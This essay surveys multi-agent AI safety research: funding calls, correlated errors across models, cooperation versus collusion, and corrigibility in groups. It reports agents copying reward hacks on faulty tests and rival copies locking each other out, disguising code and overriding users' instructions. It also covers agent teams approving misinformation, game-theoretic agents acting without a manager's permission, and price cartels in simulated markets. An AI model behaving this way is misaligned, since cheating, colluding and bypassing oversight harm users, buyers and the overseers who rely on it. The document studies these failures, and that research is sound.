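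The larger study can't settle what is tractable, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask about tractability. Its website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, presents several of the panel's comments as views on tractability, but none is about interacting agents. The drop in risk between the two futures can't be used to measure tractability either. Precautions lowered the largest risks most, and Saeri and colleagues point out that this may simply be because larger risks had more room to decrease.

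They also cite a dispute over whether the companies that supply computing power and data should be responsible for multi-agent risks. Research alone would not settle it, and more money for technical work would do little to help, because the answer depends on how much blame belongs to a distant cause and where the law should place liability.

### Methods that have not reached the leading models

In May 2026, researchers, officials and company staff from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They were fairly optimistic about progress so far with interacting agents. Work on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn together by trial and error, had shown that developers can train systems to reach cooperative outcomes more reliably. But nobody had yet applied these techniques to the most advanced AI systems, and the group noted that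 developers were not training language-model agents to deal strategically with competing or hostile agents.

Anthropic had trained Claude to resist hostile agents, so that last point was slightly too broad. But that training shows why the transfer is hard, because Anthropic partly blamed it for Claude's behaviour in Vending Bench Arena.

The older techniques were mostly developed in small simulated worlds, where researchers set the possible actions and rewards and can have the same agents interact millions of times. On the open internet, a buyer's agent may meet a seller's agent only once. It can say anything, has no information about what the seller wants, and was trained separately from the seller's agent. Still, the problems look more tractable because researchers already have methods to try that work in simple settings.

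Many researchers lack the access they need to test proposed solutions. Only the companies that own the leading models can fully retrain them. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that governments subsidise outside researchers' access to these models. Such subsidies might help this kind of work more than another grant for theory would.

### The 10-million-dollar call

Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation announced their joint call for proposals on 11 June 2026, with support from Google's charitable arm, Google.org. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists two grant sizes, up to $300,000 and up to $1 million, for academic and independent researchers. Applications closed in early August, and Google DeepMind said it expected to announce the recipients in autumn 2026.

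The call has four clusters:

- Sandboxes and testbeds: artificial environments in which many agents based on leading models deal with one another over long periods, with realistic tools, memory, budgets and ways to communicate.
- The science of agent networks: how the properties of single agents add up to the behaviour of a group, how attacks and failures spread, and how to recognise abilities or goals that only the group has.
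- Agent infrastructure: identities, reputations, commitments and proofs of what an agent has done.
- Oversight and control: ways to detect secret coordination, trace a failure to its source, and slow or stop a group of agents, even when the overseer can see only part of what they do.

Together the clusters cover most of what O'Brien and colleagues' raters favoured, but the call's budget is much smaller than the one the raters considered. They judged what $10 million would do for a single area. Giving that much to each of the six higher-ranked multi-agent areas would take $60 million, while the call has at most $10 million in total, enough for ten of the larger grants or 33 of the smaller ones. Even if every rating were correct, the survey would not show that grants of this size are enough.

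Testbeds come first because the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners regard them as the main bottleneck. Suppose one team builds a collusion detector and another designs market rules that discourage collusion. If each team tests its idea in its own simulated market, nobody can tell which works better, or whether either would work on agents people actually use. A shared, realistic environment would let researchers compare them. O'Brien and colleagues had also recommended funding multi-agent testbeds within two years, for less than $10 million.

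The reasoning is good, but the timetable doesn't quite fit it. All the proposals had the same deadline, so teams in the other clusters will probably start before the new testbeds are ready. The funders encourage teams to collaborate across clusters, but this would help only if the testbed builders released early versions. Any mistake in a shared testbed also affects every study that uses it, so the funders ask builders to work out when simulation results can be trusted.

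The third cluster includes an explicit judgement about tractability. Companies are quickly adopting shared protocols such as A2A, which lets agents from different makers exchange messages and tasks. The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners think these protocols tend to be designed more for usefulness than for security, but that replacing them would be harder than finding and repairing their weaknesses. Once thousands of companies have adopted a protocol, a safer rival has little chance of replacing it unless they all switch. Google created A2A and has ties to two of the call's five backers, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument would also apply to anyone else's protocol.

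### What the call leaves out

The call excludes ten kinds of work on the general grounds that other programmes cover them, they concern single agents, or they fall outside its technical focus on whole systems. The last reason only restates the scope, so each exclusion needs a closer look.

The call excludes commercial product development because its money is for work "that markets would not otherwise do". That test is hardest to apply to infrastructure. Companies that want their agents to trade need identities and reputation records and will pay for them, but they have less reason to pay for a public report on how criminals could abuse those records. The call can fund such a report, as well as open tools that companies may later use.

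Two of the call's exclusions have convincing reasons. The call excludes AI that helps people cooperate, for example by mediating a dispute, because the Foundation has a separate funding area for that. It also excludes solutions that need one overseer in charge of all the agents, because the multi-principal systems it targets have no such overseer. However, this focus leaves out single-principal teams, which are still the most common.

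The call also excludes toy systems, such as repeated matrix games (the Prisoner's Dilemma played many times, for example) and simple auctions with a few possible bids. A strategy that works in these settings may fail when agents can argue, search the web and remember earlier deals. Applicants can still use toy systems if they have a credible method for extending their results to realistic agents. Theory can still qualify, and the call asks for a formal definition of when a group of agents counts as an agent itself. The exclusion could do harm where researchers don't yet understand the simple case, because they would have to explain how a result will extend before they have the result.

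Purely conceptual work faces a similar problem, because the call accepts it only if it has a technical element or a plausible route to one. Before anyone can train an agent not to make threats, someone has to define how a threat differs from a hard but fair offer. "I will buy a different bicycle" is ordinary bargaining and "I will post false reviews of you" is a threat, but many cases lie between them. A good applicant could explain the technical use of such a definition, but philosophers and political scientists might not apply. Conceptual work is also cheap, so the restriction saves little money.

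The call's weakest exclusion is that it won't fund training methods for making individual agents more cooperative if researchers test them only on single agents or pairs. This is sensible for markets, where cooperation between two sellers' agents may be collusion. But the harm from a failed bargain or a threat often falls on just two sides. A team working on the bicycle problem could satisfy the rule by simulating a market with thousands of buyers and sellers, but there may be no wider population to simulate for a dispute between two very powerful AI systems, the case that worried Clifton in 2020.

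Bargaining therefore doesn't clearly fit any topic in the call. None of the example projects is about agents that fail to reach a deal because each is hiding something. Commitments, by contrast, have their own topic, which includes defences against threats. The funders describe their examples as guidance and welcome other ideas, so a strong proposal on bargaining might still succeed. But bargaining also lacked its own area in the 2025 survey, so people who take their priorities from either list could easily overlook it.

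The call also excludes work to reduce inequality in who can use capable agents, which it describes as a distinct agenda. That is reasonable for a small budget, but the two problems are connected. If the bicycle's seller can afford a much better agent than the buyer, the buyer may pay too much even when the bargaining works perfectly.

### How AI research tools change what is tractable

AI systems can now prove research-level theorems and write large amounts of software. O'Brien and colleagues gathered their ratings before most of this progress and mention such tools only briefly, suggesting that governments encourage their use in safety research. Neither expert study includes an estimate of how the tools would change tractability, so any estimate has to be inferred from what the research involves.

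In a project on the bicycle sale, a researcher first has to model the situation by deciding what information each agent has, what it can prove to the other, and what happens if one walks away. The researcher then works out the mathematics, perhaps proving that one set of rules leads to more deals than another. Next, someone writes software in which agents haggle under those rules. Finally, the researcher has to find out whether agents working for real buyers and sellers behave as they did in the simulation.

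AI should make the mathematics and the software much easier to produce, because both give quick feedback. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program's tests, so an AI system can make many attempts and discard the failures. But a computer can't check the choice of mathematical model in the same way, because a proof checker confirms only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, not that the assumptions fit the agents people use. For example, a correct theorem about agents that read each other's code won't help with the bicycle if neither company will reveal its code.

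The slow steps limit the savings. Suppose the project spends $600,000 on mathematics and software and $400,000 on choosing the model and testing it in the world. If AI cuts the cost of the first part to a tenth, the total falls from $1 million to $460,000, and a funder can pay for about twice as many projects. Even if the mathematics and software cost nothing, each project would still need $400,000.

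The areas that gain most are probably those that specialists rated less tractable because proofs were slow and difficult. In early 2025, specialists gave formal verification of AI systems (proving that a system meets its requirements) 3.09 for tractability and decision theory 3.20. They might well rate both higher today, but easier work would not in itself make either area more important.

If proving a theorem takes only an afternoon and a modest computing bill, someone will probably do it without a grant. This strengthens the case for excluding toy games from the 2026 call. It also suggests that testbed builders should spend less of their money on writing simulations and more on comparing them with real deployments. Much of the evidence for that comparison is in companies' private records, and better software won't give researchers access to them.

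AI may eventually speed up the slow steps too. It could propose hundreds of models of a negotiation and discard those that don't match what real agents do. That would require observing many negotiations between agents with different principals, and such negotiations are only beginning to take place. Agents are also changing so quickly that by the time a team has checked a simulation against one generation, customers may already be using the next.

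## Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

Developers mostly test models one at a time. The results apply to a group only if the tested property composes, meaning that a group has the property whenever all its members do.

Some safety properties hold for a group whenever they hold for each agent in it. If none of the online shop's three agents can access the company's bank account, the three together can't access it either. Other properties can fail for the group even when they hold for every agent. Suppose two agents each follow a rule never to reveal a whole password. If one reveals the first half and the other reveals the second, both have followed the rule, but the whole password is now public.

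In that case, as with the two driving models, each agent behaves the same way it did in testing. But an agent can also behave worse in a group than alone. A tester could catch that by showing a single agent the messages and shared files it would see there.

Developers also rely on limits to what a model can do, but a group of agents may be able to do more. In one experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 Claude agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws and reviewed one another's findings on a shared forum. Agents running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws this way, compared with 21 for agents that worked separately on assigned parts of the code. Much of the difference arose because the team searched more. It processed about four times as much text, and roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the assigned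 parts. Within those parts, the two methods found similar numbers of flaws for the same amount of text. But only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so a company that fixed everything the separate agents found would have left most of the flaws found by the team unfixed.

Teams did worse when agents depended on one another's work. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game in 12 hours. Agents running two older models proposed hundreds of code changes, many of which conflicted, and abandoned most of them. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by working in separate files. Only agents running Claude Sonnet 5 both shared files and completed most of their changes.

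### Shared flaws

Suppose three agents check a program, each misses 10% of the faults, and a fault gets through only if all three miss it. If their errors are independent, 0.1% of the faults get through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If the agents are copies of one model, they may all miss the same faults, and then 10% get through, even though each agent's own miss rate is the same in both cases.

Using different models reduces a group's errors less than it would if the models made mistakes independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time.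 Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

Kohli converts this overlap into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

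At that correlation, two checkers that each miss 10% of faults would both miss about 4.5%, compared with 1% if they were independent. The correlation ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 across pairs of models, so the least correlated pair would both miss 2.4% of faults and the most correlated pair 6.4%. Anderson therefore recommends monitoring agents with a model from a different family, which is good advice, although the monitor would still not be independent of the agents.

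Part of the overlap may come from the test, because people disagreed strongly on a third of the sentence pairs and the models may sometimes share a defensible reading rather than a flaw. But Kohli also got 2.0 effective votes when the models had to pick the better of two answers, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern in law. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

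Progress in AI may not stop models from making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or underlying design. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are harder for another good model to catch. Comparing answers won't reveal a mistake that every model makes consistently. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that examining activity inside the models can sometimes expose such errors, but most companies buying AI services don't have the access this requires.

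Similar agents can also cause trouble through behavior that no one would notice as a mistake in a single agent. When Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a computer system with limited capacity, they all decided to request a place about 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

### Imitation

Shared flaws exist before agents meet, but bad behaviour can also pass from one agent to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing each experiment's design and predictions in advance. Each agent got a programming problem with one incorrect visible test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests. An agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code and failing or by stopping to report the fault,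 or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Agents in teams could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labelled "accepted" or "rejected" by an automatic check. Of those that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents might copy a cheat because it shows them a method or because its acceptance looks like permission. Vaid found evidence for both. Showing lone agents a working cheat without saying where it came from raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, so the method alone had some effect. Telling lone agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests had a larger effect. Of those agents, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing any example, compared with 4 of 68 team members who saw an empty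 file and were not told this.

The cheat spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests.

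The largest experiment linked 256 agents in a network, where each could see six neighbours' work. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the cheating rate rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so a bad example doesn't always spread. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on their next problem, but this effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

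Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, used only programming problems with a faulty test, and ran four fifths of the agents on one OpenAI model. The results are strong evidence that cheating can spread this way, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how often it does in real use.

Agents can also follow the group into an honest mistake. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while facts that were each known to only one agent favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other Claude models between 17% and 36%. The agents either didn't mention what only they knew or gave way once a consensus had formed.

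### Conflicting instructions

In another Anthropic experiment, three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. They soon assumed someone was obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another's accounts, ran scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and sometimes disguised their own code as another agent's.

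Anthropic ran this 120 times for each model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Capability alone doesn't explain the improvement, because the most capable models were also quick to lock the others out, and sometimes agreed to a truce only afterwards.

The three instructions contradicted each other, so the best an agent could do was stop and ask a human, as many did. But in several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. One agent had looked for a measure that seemed neutral but would favour its own language. So even when agents settle a conflict peacefully, they can end up deciding a question their users should have decided.

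### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

If agents clash, people need to be able to step in. An agent that lets people correct it or switch it off is corrigible, and researchers study this with a model called the off-switch game. In the game, an agent can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off, but it doesn't know whether its action would do good. Waiting is useful because the person will usually block a harmful action. The agent acts without asking only if it is so confident in the action that it worries more about the person wrongly blocking it than about doing harm.

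*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that agents that would each wait if the others were switched off can form a group that doesn't wait. In an earlier version by Agrawal and colleagues, two countries' AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. If both wait for their governments, each country gets a payoff of 6. If both act at once, each gets 3. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Waiting is best if the other system waits, but acting is best if the other acts. This is a Stag Hunt, in which fear that the other will act is enough to make both act.

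The later version shows that the same thing can happen without rival interests. Two agents each run one advertising campaign for the same firm, and one manager can stop either. Each agent expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40 to 60.

With the second agent switched off, the first expects 0.49 from asking the manager and 0.48 from launching, so it asks. But if the second agent launches, the manager might respond to the first agent's request by running only the second campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. The first agent now expects −0.18 from asking and −0.10 from launching, so it launches. The second agent reasons similarly, and the only stable outcome in which neither agent randomises is that both launch without permission.

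The proof assumes that all agents and the manager share the same true payoff, that the agents choose at the same moment without talking, and that each knows what the other believes. It also assumes that the manager sometimes makes mistakes, because waiting would never be worse than acting if the manager always picked the best option.

A group of corrigible agents does stay corrigible when the agents' effects add up, so that neither campaign changes the value of the other. Agrawal and colleagues call this case "knife-edge" because small departures can break it, though how small depends on the agent. In their basic set-up, an agent waits as long as the gain it expects is between −0.5 and 0.5. An interaction worth 0.15 is enough to push an agent that expects 0.4 past the upper limit, but an agent that expects 0 could tolerate more than three times as much. The campaign agents, at 0.48, were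 already close to the limit. The theorem proves that corrigible agents can fail as a group, but it doesn't estimate how often language models will.

### Divided work

Splitting up a task can cause harm even when the agents share a goal and none of them sets a bad example. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of the same model on 12 tasks. Ten asked for a business proposal in a situation where a US regulator had taken action against a real company, such as a bank seeking higher profits from loans. In the other two, agents wrote software to recommend news articles or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

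With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. A language model graded the proposals' ethics against Anthropic's published principles for Claude, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a 1-to-7 scale. Refusals earned full marks for ethics, and single agents refused more often, but the gap was still 2.27 points when refusals were excluded. People who rated 74 proposals without knowing their source also found a gap.

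The teams' messages suggest how this happened. A manager agent divided the task, and an agent responsible for only one part, such as financial projections, did not consider who might be harmed. Some agents with a wider view objected by email. Others ignored the objectors and then stopped writing to them, so the final proposal came from those who had not objected. Review didn't help much either. In one run, an agent approved a colleague's plan to promote misinformation even though it had written a more balanced version itself.

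The choice of model mattered more than team structure. Across 90 differently organised teams, changes in size or hierarchy had little effect. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap in ethics scores between single agents and teams using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even alone, so a team could not score much lower.

### Would better training of each agent be enough?

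A sceptic could accept all these results and conclude that companies should simply train each agent better. Newer models are good evidence for this view. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 of Vaid's trials and reported the faulty test every time. When Shen and colleagues replaced Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5, the ethics gap on business proposals shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gap on the sepsis task almost vanished.

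Training can probably remove most copying of cheats, because an agent that keeps to its rules has no reason to copy teammates who break them. It can also teach agents to stop and ask when their instructions conflict, instead of sabotaging each other. These improvements may not be stable, though. Vaid cites another team's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

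Other failures would remain. On the news task, Opus 4.5 was more ethical than Opus 4.1 both alone and in teams, but the gap between working alone and working in a team was 0.14 for both models. Training can't make contradictory instructions compatible. The agents in the advertising example already meet the standard for a single corrigible agent, so training them to that standard would change nothing. If every developer improves its models in similar ways, the models' remaining errors may overlap even more.

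Some traits also help in one group and hurt in another. Anthropic tested whether an agent could choose the right route from the reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. More suspicion helps in that test, but it would hurt in the test with scattered facts, where the group had to believe a single member against the apparent consensus. An agent needs some way to tell whom to trust, such as a record of past behaviour, and it can't get that from its own training.

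The sceptic is mostly right about a team of agents that one company builds and runs, provided that the company trains and tests them in groups. The sceptic's argument is much weaker for the buyer's and seller's agents haggling over a bicycle, because neither side can retrain the other's agent. If two agents from different companies learn to cooperate too readily, they may also collude, as Claude agents did in an Anthropic price-setting market.

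### The research proposed

In their joint call, the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners ask for ways to predict a group's behaviour from its members' traits. Researchers have made the most progress on flaws that members share. Kohli's formula requires only each model's answers to the same questions and an answer key, so a company could use it today to choose which models to use as checkers, though it would have to repeat the measurement for each kind of task.

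Predicting conduct is much harder, and Vaid's results show why. GPT-4.1 cheated less than GPT-5.6 Terra when no accepted cheat was in view (9% against 17%), but more when one was (86% against 58%). A company that chose the model with the better record in ordinary tests would have got the one more easily swayed by an accepted cheat. A useful measure would have to capture how strongly an agent responds to others. Another question in the call is how group behaviour changes with the number of agents and the links between them, and whether it can change suddenly at some size. Existing experiments have produced a few isolated findings on this but no general rule.

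A second line of research tries to define when a group is itself an agent. Hammond and colleagues give the example of termites. No single termite aims to build a mound, but we can predict the colony's behaviour well by assuming that the colony does. Philosophers have long discussed companies in similar terms. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes the philosopher Christian List's view that an agent needs a representation of how things are, an aim for how they should be, and the ability to act on both. This is hard to check in a group of language models because nobody knows where to look for the group's aim.

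Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) avoid the problem by looking only at behaviour. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* defines a group as a collective agent if treating it as one rational agent with a goal correctly predicts what it does, even after someone changes the members' circumstances. They tested this on five simulated countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much to pollute. When each country adopted its median voter's choice, treating countries as single agents cut the prediction error by 89% compared with assuming that nothing would change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, treating countries as single agents made the predictions 9% worse, so those countries did not behave like agents.

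This definition is clear but not yet practical. Jørgensen and colleagues could change the simulated citizens' preferences as often as they liked, which nobody can do with thousands of agents that belong to different companies. In its call, the Foundation makes the same criticism of existing definitions, including this one, although Hammond works there. The definition also doesn't separate dangerous groups from useful ones. A well-run team of agents should behave like a single agent with a goal, so an overseer would still have to find out what the goal was.

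Testing groups before release is the most advanced of the three proposals. A developer can give the same task to one agent and to a team and compare the results, as Shen and colleagues did using code that is now public. The developer can also show a single agent an example of a teammate cheating and having the work accepted, which takes little more effort than an ordinary test. Anderson counted only two kinds of group test in system cards, which suggests that companies have been slow to adopt the available methods.

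In the experiments by Anthropic, Vaid, and Shen and colleagues, the live agents in each group ran on the same model, so the results are a poor guide to groups that mix agents from several companies. There is also no agreed limit on how much worse a team may behave than a single agent before its developer should delay a release.

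## Cooperation, and how it differs from collusion

Researchers have to decide which kind of cooperation they want before they can measure it or train agents for it. Training agents to cooperate may help when they fight over a resource or fail to reach a deal. But sellers who fix prices are also cooperating, and an agent that always gives way is easy for others to exploit.

Agents with different goals cooperate when they act in a way that leaves each of them better off than acting alone would. Suppose the bicycle's seller would accept $100 or more and the buyer would pay up to $150. Any price in between leaves both people better off than no sale, so two agents that settle on $130 have cooperated, even if they haggled hard.

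Obedience concerns an agent and its own principal. If the buyer tells the agent to offer at most $90, an obedient agent loses a deal that both people would have liked. Altruism means helping others at a cost to oneself, as the seller's agent would by selling the bicycle for $60. The agents of two rival sellers collude if they agree that neither will go below $145, because they are cooperating at the buyer's expense.

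### Why an agent should not always cooperate

Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma ten times, with the same payoffs as before. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. One kind of agent cooperates in every round. Another plays tit for tat, which means it cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. The table gives each agent's total, followed by its opponent's.

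| | Against a copy of itself | Against an agent that always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30, 30 | 0, 50 |
| Tit for tat | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |

The two agents score equally well when playing their own kind. Against the defector, the unconditional cooperator loses every round. Tit for tat loses only the first round and then defects too, scoring 0 + 9 × 1 = 9 points.

The opponent's column matters more because it shows whether a selfish partner has a reason to cooperate. Against the unconditional cooperator, an opponent gets 50 by always defecting and 30 by always cooperating, so it does better by defecting. Against tit for tat, it gets 14 by always defecting and 30 by always cooperating, so retaliation makes cooperating the better choice.

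Language models can also be exploited when they cooperate. *NetworkGames* (2025) gave agents 16 different personalities and had them play one another. Some agents with "feeling" personalities kept cooperating with "thinking" types that exploited them, and so got the worst payoff in the game.

Tit for tat has weaknesses. If one of two tit-for-tat agents defects by mistake in round three, the other retaliates in round four, the first retaliates in round five, and they alternate until the end. Each finishes with 26 points instead of 30. A known last round is also a problem, because nobody can retaliate after it. Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 32 points against tit for tat. If both sides expect a defection in round ten, they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Anthropic ran a repeated Prisoner's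 Dilemma with agents that could talk to one another. All of them settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their total rewards.

### How the same mechanism sustains a cartel

Retaliation can also keep prices high. Two sellers each pay 1 per unit for a product, and each round 100 buyers will pay up to 2 for one unit and buy from the cheaper seller. If both sellers charge 2, each sells to 50 buyers and makes 50 per round. If one cuts its price to 1.99, it sells to all 100 and makes 99 that round. The other then drops its price to 1, and neither makes any profit after that.

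Whether undercutting pays depends on how much the sellers value later rounds. The discount factor, δ, is what one unit of profit in the next round is worth now. It is close to 1 for a patient seller who expects the market to continue, and close to 0 for one who wants the money today. Keeping the price at 2 is worth

50 + 50δ + 50δ² + … = 50 ÷ (1 − δ)

Undercutting earns a seller 99 once, so neither seller undercuts if 50 ÷ (1 − δ) is at least 99, which requires a δ of about 0.495 or more. As the price cut shrinks, the threshold approaches 0.5.

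More sellers make a cartel harder to sustain, because each has a smaller share of the profit to lose and more to gain by undercutting the others. With n sellers the threshold is about 1 − 1/n, or 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight. Software agents may easily meet even the higher threshold. If they can change prices every hour, profit in the next round is worth almost as much as profit now. Agreeing on the high price in the first place is harder, but agents that can write to one another have an obvious way to do it.

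The two sellers face the Prisoner's Dilemma again, and the buyers pay for their cooperation. At a price of 1, the buyers pay a total of 100 per round for goods worth 200 to them. At a price of 2, they pay the full 200, so the cartel moves 100 per round from the buyers to the sellers.

This makes it hard to score agents on cooperation. A score based on the agents' joint profit would give the cartel the highest marks. Adding the buyers' gains to the sellers' would not reveal the cartel either, because the total is 100 with or without it. (If some buyers were unwilling to pay 2, they would go without and the total would fall.) An evaluator has to record who gains and who loses, and then judge which losses are acceptable.

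A similar agreement arose in July 2026 in a simulated vending-machine business, where OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol competed with Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch article quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, waited for the others to agree, and then cut its own price to $2.14. This lowered its margin from 65 cents to 64 but gave it a chance to win its rivals' customers. A test that rewarded agents for keeping their word would have penalized Sol for breaking the agreement, even though doing so left buyers slightly better off.

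### What the Cooperative AI Foundation asked for in 2025

In its 2025 call, the Cooperative AI Foundation named two areas as "especially high priority": understanding and evaluating the capabilities that matter for cooperation, and understanding and evaluating the propensities that matter for it. A capability is something an agent can do, and a propensity is something it tends to do. For example, the buyer's agent may have the capability to work out the lowest price the seller would take, and a propensity to lie to get that price.

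The Foundation put evaluation first because it saw the work as groundwork for building agents with good cooperative traits. Someone has to be able to measure a trait before developers can train for it or regulators can require it.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* asked researchers to define traits that affect cooperation and measure them in leading models, find out what causes them, and test how well they survive further training towards some other goal. Its examples include spite, vengefulness, attachment to a particular idea of fairness, and a desire for influence over other agents. The foundation would fund work on causes only if it aimed at a general conclusion, such as that a certain kind of training tends to produce a certain trait.

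The Foundation also told applicants to take exploitability seriously, because hardly anyone would deploy an agent that always cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Research on building such agents would therefore have little effect on the ones people use. The Foundation wanted traits that lead to mutual benefit even when some agents try to exploit the others.

It did not assume that a trait is good or bad in itself. Its example is punitiveness, which can encourage cooperation or conflict depending on the setting. The two calculations above show this, since readiness to punish protects tit for tat from the defector and also holds the cartel together.

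The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* favoured measures that separate desirable from undesirable uses of a capability. It also raised the question of how cooperation changes when one agent is much more capable than the other, for example if only one side of the bicycle sale could afford a leading model.

### The Concordia contest

The most systematic test of cooperation among language-model agents so far is a 2024 contest sponsored by the Foundation and Google DeepMind. It used Concordia, a text-based simulation in which a "game master" program describes the scene and decides what each action leads to. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on the agents that 25 teams submitted. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma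 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed only on the surrounding code, which handled tasks such as memory and arithmetic.

The agents faced five kinds of situation in which their interests partly overlapped and partly conflicted. Merchants haggled over fruit, friends chose a pub, workers decided whether to strike, two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and contestants in a reality show played short games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The teams practised on public versions, and the organisers then scored the agents on 14 scenarios the teams had not seen.

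Each agent appeared both in the majority and in the minority. When copies of the agent made up most of the group, they had to keep cooperating and withstand a few uncooperative outsiders. When the agent was the newcomer, it had to notice how the others did things and fit in. An agent that cooperates only with copies of itself would do badly as a newcomer.

The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline. Scores dropped by 10 to 20 percentage points in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion.

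These scores are now outdated as a measure of what agents can do. Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024 and sometimes produced text unrelated to the task. Several teams also said that their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios than in the final test, so the code may have fitted those scenarios too closely. The method is less dated, especially its use of unfamiliar partners.

But the contest could not separate cooperation from collusion. Smith and colleagues chose scenarios in which they already knew which actions counted as cooperative, which avoids the difficult problem of comparing one agent's gain with another's loss. Some of the final scenarios included partners who offered no opportunity to cooperate, so an agent sometimes had to hold back, but only to protect itself, not anyone else.

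The strike scenario comes closest to addressing whether cooperation harms someone else. Workers who hold out together for higher wages are sellers who refuse to undercut one another, at their employer's expense. The strike counts as cooperation in the contest, and most people would agree, since many countries protect the right to strike while banning price cartels. So harm to someone outside the group is not enough to make cooperation collusive. That also depends on laws and widely shared ideas of fairness, which the agents' payoffs don't include.

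### Cartels and lies in simulated markets

In later experiments, far more capable models colluded without being asked to. Anthropic put between three and eight Claude agents in a market where each bought the same product for 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to coordinate almost at once. In the first round, one warned the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

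The agents had no direct channel, but they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching prices alone are weak evidence of it, because sellers with identical costs would also end up with identical prices, at about 10, under fierce competition. The price level would distinguish collusion from competition, but Anthropic does not report it for these runs.

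In Andon Labs's Vending-Bench Arena, agents each manage a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year, buying stock by email and trying to make as much money as they can. In early 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel there. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic left out the training it blamed for such conduct, including the part meant to help Claude resist hostile agents.

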